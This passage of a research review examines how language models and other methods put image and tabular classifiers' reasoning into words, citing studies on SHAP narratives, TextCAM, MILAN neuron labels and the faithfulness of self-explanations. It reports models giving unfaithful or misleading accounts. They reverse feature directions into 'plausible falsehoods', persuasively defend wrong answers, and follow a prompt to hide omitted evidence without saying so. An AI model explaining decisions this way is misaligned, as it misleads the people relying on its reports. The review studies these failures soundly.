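| Making the same credit decision as the model | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first two differences are statistically significant. The improvement of 50 percentage points probably overstates the benefit, because the prompt told GPT-4 to end each story with a summary, and the question asked for one. The second question, about what the model would do, is a better test of understanding. But a SHAP score doesn't generally show whether increasing a feature would raise the output, so some correct answers may have come from the participants' or GPT-4's common sense. Each question also concerned a different applicant, so every row compares a story about one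 applicant with a plot for another, and one of the two cases may have been easier.

The last row shows that stories did not make people agree with the model more often. Martens and colleagues see this as compatible with understanding, because people can follow a model's reasons and still disagree with them. They did not measure whether participants made good decisions. People took 10.6% longer with the stories.

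The survey measured how well people understood the explanation, so a mistake in a story could lead them to understand the wrong thing. In one published example, the applicant's housing is "rent" in the data, but the story describes them as living "in their own house".

### Do newer language models make the same mistakes?

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (*How good is my story?*, 2024) checked such stories automatically. A second language model read each story without the SHAP table and listed the value, direction of influence (the sign) and importance rank that the story gave for each feature. A program then compared the list with the table and calculated the share of values, signs and ranks that matched. If a story swaps two features in the ranking, the program counts two mistakes, so accuracy tends to look worse for rank than for value or sign.

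Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) report the most recent measurement in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. They asked five language models to explain unfavourable decisions about 100 people in each of four datasets, which covered credit, promotion, remedial classes and admission to law school. They gave the models the feature values, the predicted probability and the SHAP scores of the three most important features.

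| Writer | Values correct | Signs correct | Order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

Misquoted evidence, like the "bad premise", is now uncommon, but small models still produce it. In explanations to some employees who had received outside job offers, GPT-4o mini misstated the number of offers as "few", because that was the usual answer among people who got a promotion.

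How often an explanation gets a feature's direction wrong now depends mainly on which language model writes it. If errors were independent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would get all three directions right in about 96% of its explanations, and GPT-4o mini in about 36%. In 86% of the direction errors, the language model presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call this a plausible falsehood. For instance, having one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because more experience seems better. Women and young employees more often had so little experience, so they also received more false explanations. GPT-4o mini gave the correct direction of the most important feature to 70% of men and 37% of women.

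Larger models do this less often, but they still do it. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed every sign in the table, so that scoring goals appeared to reduce a football team's chance of an award. A faithful explanation would have kept the reversed signs, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other models changed between 15% and 31% of them back to the sensible direction. With the true tables, the same models got at least 96% of the signs right, about as many as people who wrote explanations from the same data. High accuracy on ordinary cases can therefore hide a tendency to write what is likely instead of what the table contains. Surprising scores in the table are also the ones most likely to reveal a fault in the classifier.

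Even the best models are still weakest at conveying the order of importance, partly because they replace numbers with words. He and Martens (2026), in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, describe a story in which one feature "slightly" improved a team's chances and another gave them a "minor" boost. Language models that read the story disagreed about which feature was more important, and a person might too.

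Checking the stories can remove most of their errors. He and Martens began with 100 stories by DeepSeek-V3, about 30 of which contained at least one error. They had chosen the worst of four batches to leave room for improvement. After a program pointed out the mistakes and Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised the stories in two rounds, only three still had reported errors. But when the feedback also covered style, to make the writing smoother, 25 to 28 faulty stories remained, and the order of importance became less accurate than at the start. Some of the stylistic advice was to group similar features together, or to change a surprising influence to match common sense.

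None of these studies shows whether newer models still have GPT-3.5's problem with picking out the important words. GPT-3.5 had to find them among dozens of bracketed scores, whereas the newer models received three or four features, already sorted. The figures for tables may therefore be too optimistic for long texts.

### The limit of a perfect verbalisation

Suppose that a writer made no mistakes at all. The classifier $m$ appears in the formula for the explainer but not in the one for the verbaliser, so everything the sentence reveals about the classifier has to pass through the scores. Information theory expresses this as an inequality:

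$$I(m; S_V \mid W) \le I(m; S \mid W)$$

The left side is how much the sentence reveals about which classifier produced it, for someone who already has the text, and the right side is how much the scores reveal. Putting the scores into words can preserve that information or lose some of it, but can't add to it. If the writer is also given the predicted label, as GPT-3.5 was, the label belongs on the right side too, but the argument is the same.

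Putting a saliency map into words can still be useful, because people often miss information that the scores contain. The readers of Forrest and colleagues' table had all the numbers they needed to see that the decision was not close. But a fluent sentence doesn't necessarily make the information easier to use. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) used attributions to explain how three language models had answered questions about short passages. Another language model then predicted their answers to a different question about the same passage. A template that quoted the most important sentence increased the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points. When a language model rewrote the selected evidence more fluently, the increase was only about 2 points. Templates that named single words made almost no difference. People might respond differently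 from the model that made the predictions.

Anything in a story that goes beyond the scores comes from the writer. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call these additions assumptions, and keep them separate from faithfulness because they can't be checked against the table. For example, the scores may show that a large number of fouls reduced a football team's chance of an award, and the language model may add that people don't appreciate aggressive play. That may be true of football, but it isn't evidence that the classifier represents aggression.

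Language models can easily produce such additions for almost any scores. When Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the signs of the scores, the models gave reasons for the reversed influences too, and those reasons did not consistently sound more unusual by a rough automatic measure. The additions can also contradict what the model was told about the classifier. Van den Bulck and colleagues stated in their prompts that the classifier had not used students' health to predict their results, but GPT-4o mini still told one student that poor health "can significantly affect your ability to focus and perform well in school".

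Readers can't easily detect this. Martens and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to explain why a classifier had mislabelled photographs. In some cases GPT-4 was told which part of the picture changed the label when blurred, and in others it was given only the label and a description of the picture. Participants found the explanations written with the blurring evidence at least as convincing as their own in 75.4% of cases, and those written without it still did as well in 66.8%.

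The two zebra classifiers in the example had identical maps, although one relied mainly on stripes and the other on the animal's outline. A perfect verbaliser would write the same sentence for both, perhaps "The animal's body raised the score for 'zebra'." If a writer added "because of its stripes", readers would probably find the explanation better, but it would be right about one classifier and mostly wrong about the other. To know which classifier it was right about, the writer would need evidence that the map doesn't contain, such as how strongly each classifier weighted its texture and shape channels.

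## Can words name what an image classifier has detected?

Naming the property that a classifier detected requires looking at the network's channels before Grad-CAM adds them up. Methods that do this can produce different words for two classifiers with identical maps. They are weakest at naming the channels, because the names often cover only part of what a channel responds to, and some are wrong.

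### Showing the heatmap to a second model

A quicker way to get a description in words is to show the heatmap to a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. In *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025) compute a Grad-CAM map and black out the low-scoring parts of the photograph. The vision-language model receives the masked photograph and the predicted label, explains how the visible part relates to the label, and rates the classifier's focus from 0 to 5.

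The researchers read the texts for 200 images and rejected any that contained false information, did not match the predicted object or contradicted their own rating. They also tried an ordinary heatmap laid over the photograph:

| Texts accepted | Heatmap | Blacked-out photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-flash | 54.2% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% | 85.6% |

The acceptance rate depended on which model wrote the text and how clearly the photograph was shown to it, and neither depends on the classifier. Blacking out the background works better than overlaying a heatmap because the heatmap's colours hide details of the object. But it doesn't show which of those details the classifier responded to. If the image shows a yellow, hooked beak, a vision-language model can mention both the colour and the shape, whether or not the classifier responded to either.

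The method is better suited to detecting when a classifier relies on the wrong part of an image. Nguyen and colleagues trained 31 classifiers to tell cats from dogs, some of them on pictures where a red dot marked the cats. The share of cases in which a classifier was wrong or received a low rating had a correlation of about 0.7 with biased training. A plain saliency map could also have revealed a dot in the corner.

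### How TextCAM turns channels into phrases

TextCAM, the method of Zhao and colleagues, uses the same weighted channels as Grad-CAM, but it replaces each channel's grid with a direction in the space of CLIP. CLIP turns images and phrases into vectors (lists of numbers) so that an image and a phrase that fits it have similar vectors. TextCAM works in four steps:

1. For each channel, it finds the 100 reference images that activate the channel most and the 100 that activate it least.
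2. CLIP turns these images into vectors, and a statistical technique called linear discriminant analysis finds the direction $p_j$ that best separates the two groups. If stripes are common in the first group and rare in the second, this direction should be close to CLIP's vector for "striped".
3. For the image in question, TextCAM multiplies each direction by the channel's average activation $a_j$ and its weight for the predicted class $w_j^c$, then adds up the results:

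$$T_c(x) = \sum_j w_j^c\, a_j\, p_j$$

4. It looks for a few phrases whose vectors, added together, come close to $T_c(x)$.

The sum would lean towards "striped" for one zebra classifier and towards the animal's outline for the other, because each weight multiplies a different direction.

The phrases come from a vocabulary of colours, textures, shapes, objects and abstract concepts, which the researchers compiled with ChatGPT. If the columns of $E$ are the vectors of these phrases and $\omega$ says how much of each to use, step 4 minimises

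$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert T_c - E\omega \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert \omega \rVert_1 + \beta\, \omega^{\top} G\, \omega, \qquad \omega \ge 0.$$

The first term rewards a close match and the second keeps the list short. The third uses the similarities in $G$ to penalise pairs of phrases with similar meanings, so that the list doesn't fill up with synonyms. TextCAM reports five phrases by default.

TextCAM can also draw a separate map for each phrase. It groups the channels by assigning each one to the phrase with the nearest vector, then moves channels between groups as long as this brings the groups' averages closer to their phrases. Adding up the channels in one group gives the map for that phrase. For a photograph of an American egret, the maps for "gangly", "feathered" and "long-necked" each had a different bright region. Since every channel belongs to exactly one group, the raw maps add up to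 the original map. But the software rescales each map for display, so a viewer can't see which phrase contributed most.

### What TextCAM's tests measured

The most convincing test uses computer-generated pictures of red or blue cubes and balls. Zhao and colleagues trained two classifiers on top of the same frozen network, one to recognise shape and the other colour. In their examples, the two classifiers' heatmaps were nearly identical, both highlighting the object. But TextCAM's first word named the correct shape for the shape classifier and the correct colour for the colour classifier, on all 100 test images for each. This is a simple version of the zebra problem, and TextCAM solved it. However, it had only six words to choose from, and they always included the right answer. For ordinary photographs, where the vocabulary is large and nobody knows the right answer, Zhao and colleagues show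 examples but report no score.

Another test used networks trained on photographs, clip art, sketches or quick doodles and restricted the vocabulary to words for colour, shape and texture. TextCAM mostly gave shape words for the networks trained on sketches and doodles, and more colour words for the one trained on clip art. A faithful method would be expected to give this result, but so would a method whose words only described the reference images, since sketches with little colour can hardly differ in colour.

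The last test used a shape classifier with a known fault. Its training pictures mostly showed blue cubes, red balls and yellow cylinders. Zhao and colleagues switched off the 175 of its 2,048 channels that were most useful for recognising colour.

| Accuracy in recognising shape | All channels | Colour channels off |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures with the same colour bias | 87.7% | 95.3% |
| Pictures with balanced colours | 75.7% | 84.3% |
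| Difference | 12.0 points | 11.0 points |

Afterwards, TextCAM's phrases shifted from colour to shape while the Grad-CAM maps stayed much the same, which the researchers take as a sign that the classifier relied less on the shortcut. The last row of the table suggests otherwise, because a classifier that ignored colour should do about equally well on both sets, and the difference in performance hardly changed. The phrases may therefore have exaggerated the improvement. Also, a separate program trained on colour labels, not TextCAM, found the colour channels.

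### From influential neurons to a paragraph

Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, keep the channels separate for longer and write whole paragraphs. Researchers in this area usually call a channel a neuron. The pipeline first selects the ten neurons that mattered most to the prediction, using layer-wise relevance propagation, in which each neuron $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the neurons $i$ that fed into it:

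$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ times the weight of its connection to $j$. If a neuron with a relevance of 1 receives 3 units from one neuron and 1 unit from another, those two neurons get relevances of 0.75 and 0.25.

Next, a labelling method called MILAN gives each selected neuron a short description, such as "gushes of water". To show where the neuron was active, the program divides its activation map into a three-by-three grid and keeps the cells in which the activation exceeded half of its maximum. Simple rules merge the cells, so that the three along the top become "entire top". The resulting structured record contains the predicted class and, for each neuron, a description and a list of positions. GPT-4 turns this record into text without access to the photograph.

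Wojciechowski and colleagues compared the pipeline with an image-captioning system and with NLX-GPT, which answers questions about images and gives reasons. Neither system has access to the classifier's decision process. Ten people, half of them researchers who had published on XAI, each rated 30 explanations from 1 to 5. In separate experiments, people used the explanations to interfere with the classifier. They either covered the parts of the image that an explanation mentioned, or read the explanation and then used a list of MILAN's neuron descriptions to choose up to five neurons to switch off.

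| | Captions | NLX-GPT | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 4.32 | 3.65 | 3.71 |
| Convincing | 2.08 | 2.25 | 3.07 |
| Gives insight into the decision | 1.94 | 2.21 | 3.17 |
| Prediction changed after covering | 50% | 60% | 88% |
| Prediction changed after switching off neurons | 20% | 19% | 66% |

The last row mainly supports the selection of the neurons and is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it looks. Suppose MILAN had labelled a neuron for brass instruments "noodle dishes". The explanation would mention noodle dishes, the reader would find "noodle dishes" on the list, and switching off that neuron would change the prediction just as much. The test can't detect a wrong label because the same label appears in both the explanation and the list. The covering experiment is a better test of the text, although the pipeline's explanations are longer and mention more regions,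 which may have led people to cover more of the image.

A more serious problem is that, in the final step, GPT-4 was instructed to leave out detected objects that don't fit the predicted class, and never to mention that it had left anything out. The prompt gives the example of "animal heads" when the class is "dentist". If a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark, its record might include "text", and GPT-4 would be following its instructions if it left that out. Readers are therefore unlikely to see the evidence that would best expose a fault.

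GPT-4 also interprets the details it keeps. In one explanation of the label "volcano", it wrote that the classifier had detected "a gusher of water, which could be interpreted as lava". The record's design provides no basis for the remark about lava. Raters who compared GPT-4's texts with the records found added information in 8% of the texts and important omissions in 44%, and considered 58% acceptable overall. Llama 3 70B, an open model, added information in 46% of its texts.

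### How MILAN labels a neuron

Both methods need to connect a neuron with words. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) takes the most direct approach, training a program called MILAN on people's descriptions. MILAN represents each neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, with a mask showing where in each image the activation was high. The researchers collected such sets for about 20,000 neurons in seven networks and asked three people to describe what the regions in each set had in common.

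They used the resulting 60,000 descriptions to train two models. One estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would describe the set of regions $E$ with the words $d$. The other estimates $p(d)$, the probability of that description for any neuron at all. MILAN generates up to 50 candidates and picks the one with the highest value of

$$\log p(d \mid E) - 0.2 \log p(d).$$

The second term offsets the advantage of phrases that fit almost anything. Suppose a neuron responds to grass near animals, and the first model gives "animals" a probability of 0.10 and "grass near animals" 0.08. If the phrases' general probabilities are 0.05 and 0.0001, their scores (with natural logarithms) are −1.70 and −0.68, so the more specific description scores higher.

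These labels can be useful even if they aren't perfect. In one experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on images, half of which had the correct category written in a corner, then tested it on images with random category names written on them. Its accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on images without misleading text. MILAN identified 300 neurons that responded to text, and deleting 13 of them raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 points. Deleting neurons chosen without regard to their labels raised it by less than one point. The researchers used the misleading images to decide when to stop deleting neurons; when they didn't, the gain was 3.1 points.

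### What the labels get wrong

The MILAN paper also reports the method's mistakes. MILAN gave the label "noodle dishes" to a neuron that responded to brass instruments, among other things. It labelled another neuron "similar color patterns", though that neuron responded to sea life. For a third, it described the athletes in the picture, but the crowd behind them had activated the neuron. A vague label can look reasonable in the final explanation. For example, one of GPT-4's explanations for "coral reef" cites "similar color patterns, which are common in coral reef environments".

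*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tested labels by giving them to an image generator. If a label is right, the neuron should respond more strongly to pictures generated from it than to ordinary pictures. The score is the probability that a random generated picture activates the neuron more than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test, which measures how well the presence of the labelled thing correlates with the neuron's activation across all images, not just those that activate it most. In the table, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT are labelling methods that choose from a list of candidate words.

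| | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, generated pictures | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50, generated pictures | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ResNet50, correlation over all images | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

MILAN's labels scored close to chance on ResNet18, the type of network that Wojciechowski and colleagues explained. The low score may be partly due to the image generator, because labels such as "white areas" are hard to draw. Wojciechowski and colleagues say that MILAN's captioning does not reduce faithfulness as long as the captions are good enough, but this result suggests that the captions may not have been.

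The other two methods did very well in one test and poorly in the other, which can happen when a label is too narrow. If a neuron responds to all dogs and its label is "husky", generated huskies will activate it reliably, but most of the images that activate it will contain no husky. The correlation in the table comes from an automatic test. Oikarinen and colleagues also paid people to mark which images contained the labelled thing, for 200 neurons and five methods. The best method averaged a correlation of only about 0.19, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation in activation. The raters made mistakes, which lowers the figure. Still, an explanation of a single prediction often involves moderate activations, and labels based on the strongest ones may not apply to them.

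Some common ways of scoring labels are unreliable. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) found in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that many scores stayed the same after massive changes to the data recording which images contain a concept.

Neurons also often respond to several unrelated things. One neuron labelled by MILAN was active for both dog faces and cupcakes, but its label left out the cupcakes. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an earlier labelling project, FALCON, only about 20% of neurons met the project's criteria for being explainable. A single phrase for any of the others will be at best partly right.

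Methods that choose from a fixed list can also lack the right word. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) starts with the names of 1,000 object categories and uses a language model to suggest better ones. An image generator draws each suggestion, and the method keeps or rejects it based on the neuron's response. One neuron's label from the initial list was "pool table", but the neuron responded more strongly to "weightlifting". On average, the best label for a quarter of the neurons was not on the initial list. LINE is less suitable for specialised subjects such as medical imaging, where the generator may not be able to draw the suggestion.

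The most misleading labels name something that merely tends to appear alongside the real feature. Bouanani and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to cardboard cartons but gets the label "cat", because cats often sit in cartons. Its strongest images contain both, so they can't show which one matters. The remedy is to find, for each of these images, a similar one that activates the neuron only weakly, such as a cat without a carton. The method then removes what the two have in common:

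$$v = \phi^{+} - \gamma\,\langle \phi^{+}, \phi^{-} \rangle\, \phi^{-}$$

Here $\phi^{+}$ and $\phi^{-}$ are the CLIP vectors of the strong and the weak image, and $\gamma$ sets how much to remove. If $\phi^{+}$ is 0.8 parts "carton" and 0.6 parts "cat", $\phi^{-}$ is pure "cat" and the two concepts are unrelated, then $\gamma = 1$ leaves only the carton. If the concepts overlap, the subtraction also removes some of the carton. Bouanani and colleagues report better labels on automatic tests. TextCAM may be more likely to leave the cat in, because it compares a neuron's strongest images with its weakest, which may show neither cats nor cartons.

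Another response is to report the uncertainty. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a procedure that gives each neuron a set of possible concepts, with a statistical guarantee on the probability that the set contains the true one.

### Do named concepts forecast behaviour?

If a concept really influences a model, adding it to an image should change the output in the predicted direction. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, tested this on models that answer questions about images. Their method doesn't label neurons. It starts with a list of up to 20,000 words and looks for each one inside the model:

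1. A CLIP-type model scores how well each word fits each image.
2. For each word, a linear regression predicts these scores from the model's internal activations. Its weights give a direction $v_k$ that stands for the word.
3. The program calculates how much the log-probability $S$ of an answer, such as "malignant", would change if the activations $a_i$ moved slightly in that direction, and averages over the images:

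$$\psi_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \langle \nabla_{a_i} S,\, v_k \rangle$$

4. It repeats the process on resampled images and keeps the words whose effect is statistically significant.

The researchers first tried this on models they had trained on simple shapes, where they could measure the true effect of each feature. The correlation between $\psi_k$ and the true effect was 0.53 overall. It was above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs of features, but the method failed for left versus right and top versus bottom, which are differences in location that saliency maps show well.

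They also set up a misleading case. During training, one feature usually appeared in negative examples, so the models learned to treat it as evidence against a positive answer. In the images used for the explanation, the same feature usually appeared in positive examples. Concept ranking gave the correct direction of the feature's effect 92% of the time. A method that only compared the words with the model's outputs, without using the model's internals, was correct 18% of the time. A writer who sees only images and predictions could make the same mistake.

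In the main experiment, the researchers asked the model OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct whether skin lesions were malignant. The words that raised the probability of "malignant" included "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae" (spots caused by bleeding under the skin). When the researchers looked at the images that most strongly activated these concepts, they found blue and purple ink. Dermatologists often mark a lesion this way before a biopsy, so the ink is a clue that a doctor was already suspicious.

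At least one of the two concepts was significant in every situation except lighter skin with labelled example cases in the prompt. The researchers therefore predicted that purple marks would make "malignant" more likely on darker skin with or without the examples, but on lighter skin only without them. They drew four purple dots on generated pictures of healthy skin, and the model's answers changed as predicted. In a related model, words such as "collar" and "neck" lowered the probability of "malignant", and so did pictures of faces and necks.

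The researchers' correct forecast is better evidence than any of the ratings, because it was about new images and could have been wrong. But they made it only after looking at the example images and replacing both labels with a better one. Someone who took the label "purpura" literally might have concluded that the model used a medical sign, when it was responding to ink. Janizek and colleagues therefore describe the method as a way of generating hypotheses for people to check. The method also needs access to the model's gradients, which rules out most commercial models.

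### Have people used these words to predict a classifier?

None of these studies measured whether explanations in words help people predict what a classifier will do. Zhao and colleagues write that TextCAM improves human understanding, but they did not test it on people.

| Method | What the writer receives | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Masked photograph or heatmap, predicted label | The researchers' own judgements of the texts |
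| TextCAM | Channel weights and activations, CLIP vectors | Automatic scores and examples |
| Wojciechowski and colleagues | Influential neurons, their labels and positions, predicted label | Ratings by ten people, covering images, switching off neurons |
| MILAN | Image regions that activate a neuron | Agreement with people's descriptions, deleting neurons |
| Janizek and colleagues | Activations, gradients, CLIP-type word scores | The researchers' own forecasts, tested on new images |

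A good first test would adapt the experiment on kit foxes and red foxes, in which saliency maps did not help people. One group could study the network's predictions with maps alone and another with maps and TextCAM's phrases, and then both would predict its answers for new foxes. A third group should get phrases from a writer who had seen only the photograph and the predicted label. Without that group, researchers couldn't tell whether any improvement came from information about the classifier or from a good description of foxes.

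## Does a generated explanation report what the classifier did?

TextCAM and the neuron pipeline use evidence from inside the classifier to generate their explanations, but many other language explanations have no such basis. They may come from a generator trained on sentences written by people, a separate language model that is given only the input and the label, or the classifier itself, if it is a language model. All three can produce convincing reasons that have little to do with how the classifier reached its answer. Recent experiments show that a language model's explanation of its own answer helps to predict its behaviour, but another model's explanation of the same answer helps almost as much.

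### Learning to give reasons from people

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, trained a generator to explain, for example, that a bird is a western grebe because it has a long white neck, a pointed yellow beak and a red eye. The generator received the predicted species and the features that the second-to-last layer of a bird classifier had extracted from the photograph, but no information about how the classifier had weighted those features.

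The training sentences came from people who had described photographs of birds without explaining anything. To turn descriptions into explanations, the researchers rewarded sentences that set one species apart from the others. The generator learned to minimise

$$L_R - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[p(C \mid \tilde{w})\big],$$

where $L_R$ measures how poorly the generator predicts the words of the human descriptions. The second term is the reward. A separate program reads only the generated sentence $\tilde{w}$, and $p(C \mid \tilde{w})$ is the probability it gives to the correct species $C$. This program identified the species from 59% of the finished explanations, compared with 22% of sentences from an ordinary description generator.

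The reward depends on facts about birds, not about the classifier. An explanation that mentions the red eye of a red-eyed species earns a high reward whether or not the classifier responded to the eye. Hendricks and colleagues acknowledge this and distinguish "introspection", which explains how a model reached its output, from "justification", which explains how the visible evidence fits the output. They aimed only for justification.

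A wrong label could make the generator mention colours that weren't in the photograph, as happened when the researchers labelled a picture of a cliff swallow "painted bunting". Two experienced bird watchers ranked five sentences for each of 91 photographs. The full system came first, with an average rank of 2.78, but a generator given only the species, not the photograph, came second, with 2.92.

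A follow-up, *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018), matches each phrase to a region of the image and ranks sentences by how well they fit. This can catch the bunting's missing colours. But a mention of a red eye that is in the picture will still pass, even if the classifier ignored the eye.

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) paid annotators to write the explanations in *e-SNLI*. The task is to decide whether one sentence implies a second (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Annotators saw both sentences and the correct label, then explained the label. One wrote that an adult holding a stick is using their hands and so can't be "empty-handed". A model that learns from such examples learns how people justify correct answers, which may not be how the model finds them.

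The same dataset contains a shortcut that can make a generated explanation very different from what the classifier did. Earlier researchers found that a network could get 67% of the labels right from the second sentence alone, partly because words like "nobody" and "sleeping" occur mostly in contradictions. A classifier might rely on the word "nobody", but a generator trained on the annotators' reasons would be unlikely to learn to say so.

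In the first model that Camburu and colleagues built, one component predicted the label and another wrote the explanation, starting from that label. Both used the same features, but nothing made them use those features in the same way. The model labelled 80 of the first 100 test examples correctly, but only about 35% of its explanations for those 80 were correct. When the model gives an incorrect explanation for a correct label, this suggests that the label did not depend on the stated reason.

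Their second design reversed the order. One network wrote an explanation, and another read only the explanation and chose the label. This raised the share of correct explanations to 64% but lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. The explanation determines the label in this design, but nobody knows why the first network wrote it. The wording alone may also reveal the label. A network that saw only the annotators' explanations identified the label 97% of the time, since a phrase like "does not imply" points to "neutral" whatever the sentences are about.

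### Convincing reasons for wrong labels

A modern language model can write such reasons without special training or access to the classifier. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) gave language models 500 multiple-choice questions, each with a wrong answer, and told them to convince an audience that the answer was definitely correct. One question was what the government sometimes has too much of. The correct choice was "control", but ChatGPT argued for "trouble", saying that governments face many conflicts and challenges.

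People rated how convincing each wrong answer was as 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading the explanation. GPT-4's explanations raised the average from 2.96 to 3.53. The increases for Claude (3.66 to 3.72) and ChatGPT (3.74 to 3.84) were statistically significant but tiny. The average ratings before the explanations varied across models by more than any of these increases, even though the questions were the same, so these figures are a poor basis for judging which model is most persuasive.

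Raters gave GPT-4's explanations an average of 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness, although every explanation supported a wrong answer. These were the most tempting wrong answers, and the prompt required a one-sided argument. But a language model asked to explain a classifier's label is in a similar position, because it has to defend whatever label it receives and can do so without saying anything false.

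An explanation can defend a wrong answer by changing the question. In one pair from the sentence task, the first sentence describes two boys throwing pebbles into water and the second repeats this with less detail, so the label should be "entailment". GPT-4 defended "neutral" by arguing that the second sentence was not a comprehensive summary of the first. Ajwani and colleagues used a language model to check the explanations for persuasion strategies, and it flagged this kind of reframing in over 90% of the explanations for sentence pairs. They did not check explanations of correct answers, which may reframe the question just as often.

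### When the classifier explains itself

A language model can label an input and then explain the label in the same conversation. It can also write out its reasoning before labeling the input, which is called chain-of-thought. In both cases the same model classifies and explains, so its explanation could in principle draw on its own internal processing.

A generated explanation may not report what the classifier did. A model that explains its answer afterwards can produce a plausible reason from the input and the answer alone, as another model could. Chain-of-thought text comes before the answer and can influence it, but the answer can also depend on things the text leaves out. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, says self-explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection. It adds that asking for an explanation can make a model less accurate, so the explained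 answer may differ from the one it would have given without the request.

Unlike a verbalisation, a free-text reason has no scores to check it against, and the reasoning that led to a language model's prediction is usually unknown, as *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) points out. Researchers therefore test these explanations indirectly, by checking what a reader can predict with their help or by changing the input and seeing whether the explanation changes accordingly.

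### Does the explanation give away the label?

The simplest test is whether a reader can predict the label better with the explanation than without it. This is too easy when the explanation gives away the label, which is called label leakage. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimate that human explanations do this about 97% of the time in e-SNLI and 85% of the time in a set of commonsense questions. They don't consider leakage a fault, since a good explanation often makes the answer obvious, but they wanted to know what else an explanation contributes.

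Their reader, or simulator, is a language model. It predicts the classifier's label $\hat{y}$ three times, from the input $x$ alone, from the explanation $\hat{e}$ alone, and from both. If it succeeds with the explanation alone, that explanation counts as leaking. The researchers then calculate the average benefit of the explanation separately for the $n_1$ leaking and the $n_0$ non-leaking cases, and give both groups equal weight:

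$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i \in \text{group } k} \big(\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, \hat{e}_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i]\big), \qquad \text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1)$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the simulator predicts the label correctly from the information after the bar, and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak:

| Correct predictions | Leaking (80) | Not leaking (20) | All (100) |
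|---|---|---|---|
| From the input alone | 60 (75%) | 14 (70%) | 74% |
| With the explanation | 80 (100%) | 12 (60%) | 92% |
| Difference in points | +25 | −10 | +18 |

The overall improvement of 18 points hides the fact that the non-leaking explanations did harm. The adjusted score is (25 − 10)/2 = 7.5.

The adjustment makes a large difference. On e-SNLI, the simulator predicted one model's labels with 93.7% accuracy when it had the explanations, but that model's adjusted score was −15.8 because its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the simulator. Another model, which wrote an explanation for every possible label before choosing a label, scored +6.7. Paid raters were not a good substitute for the test, because their ratings had no clear relationship with the adjusted score and the best predictor of a high rating was leakage.

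The correction is only partial. When an explanation leaks, the simulator is almost certain to be right, so the leaking group nearly always shows a benefit. If the 20 non-leaking explanations in the example had made no difference, the score would still have been 12.5, entirely because of leakage. The simulator is also an imperfect substitute for people: when three of the researchers took its place for 600 examples, their scores for individual examples had a correlation of only 0.29 with the simulator's.

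### Changing the input

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, look for cases in which they know part of the real reason because they put it there. Their first test has three steps:

1. A program inserts a word or short phrase at various places in the input.
2. The researchers keep the insertions that change the classifier's label.
3. They check the explanation of the new label. If it contains none of the inserted words, they count it as unfaithful.

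In one example, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit and the second is "A tall person in a suit." The model's label was "neutral". When the program changed the second sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit", the label became "contradiction", which makes sense because the man's suit is black. But the model's explanation was that a man is not a tall person.

The researchers tested four kinds of model on three datasets. The ranges in the table cover all four:

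| | An insertion changed the label | Explanation omitted it (share of changed cases) | Explanation omitted it (share of all cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 61–67% | 49–58% | 31–37% |
| Commonsense questions | 57–67% | 82–88% | 49–59% |
| Choosing the sentence that defies common sense | 58–63% | 74–84% | 43–52% |

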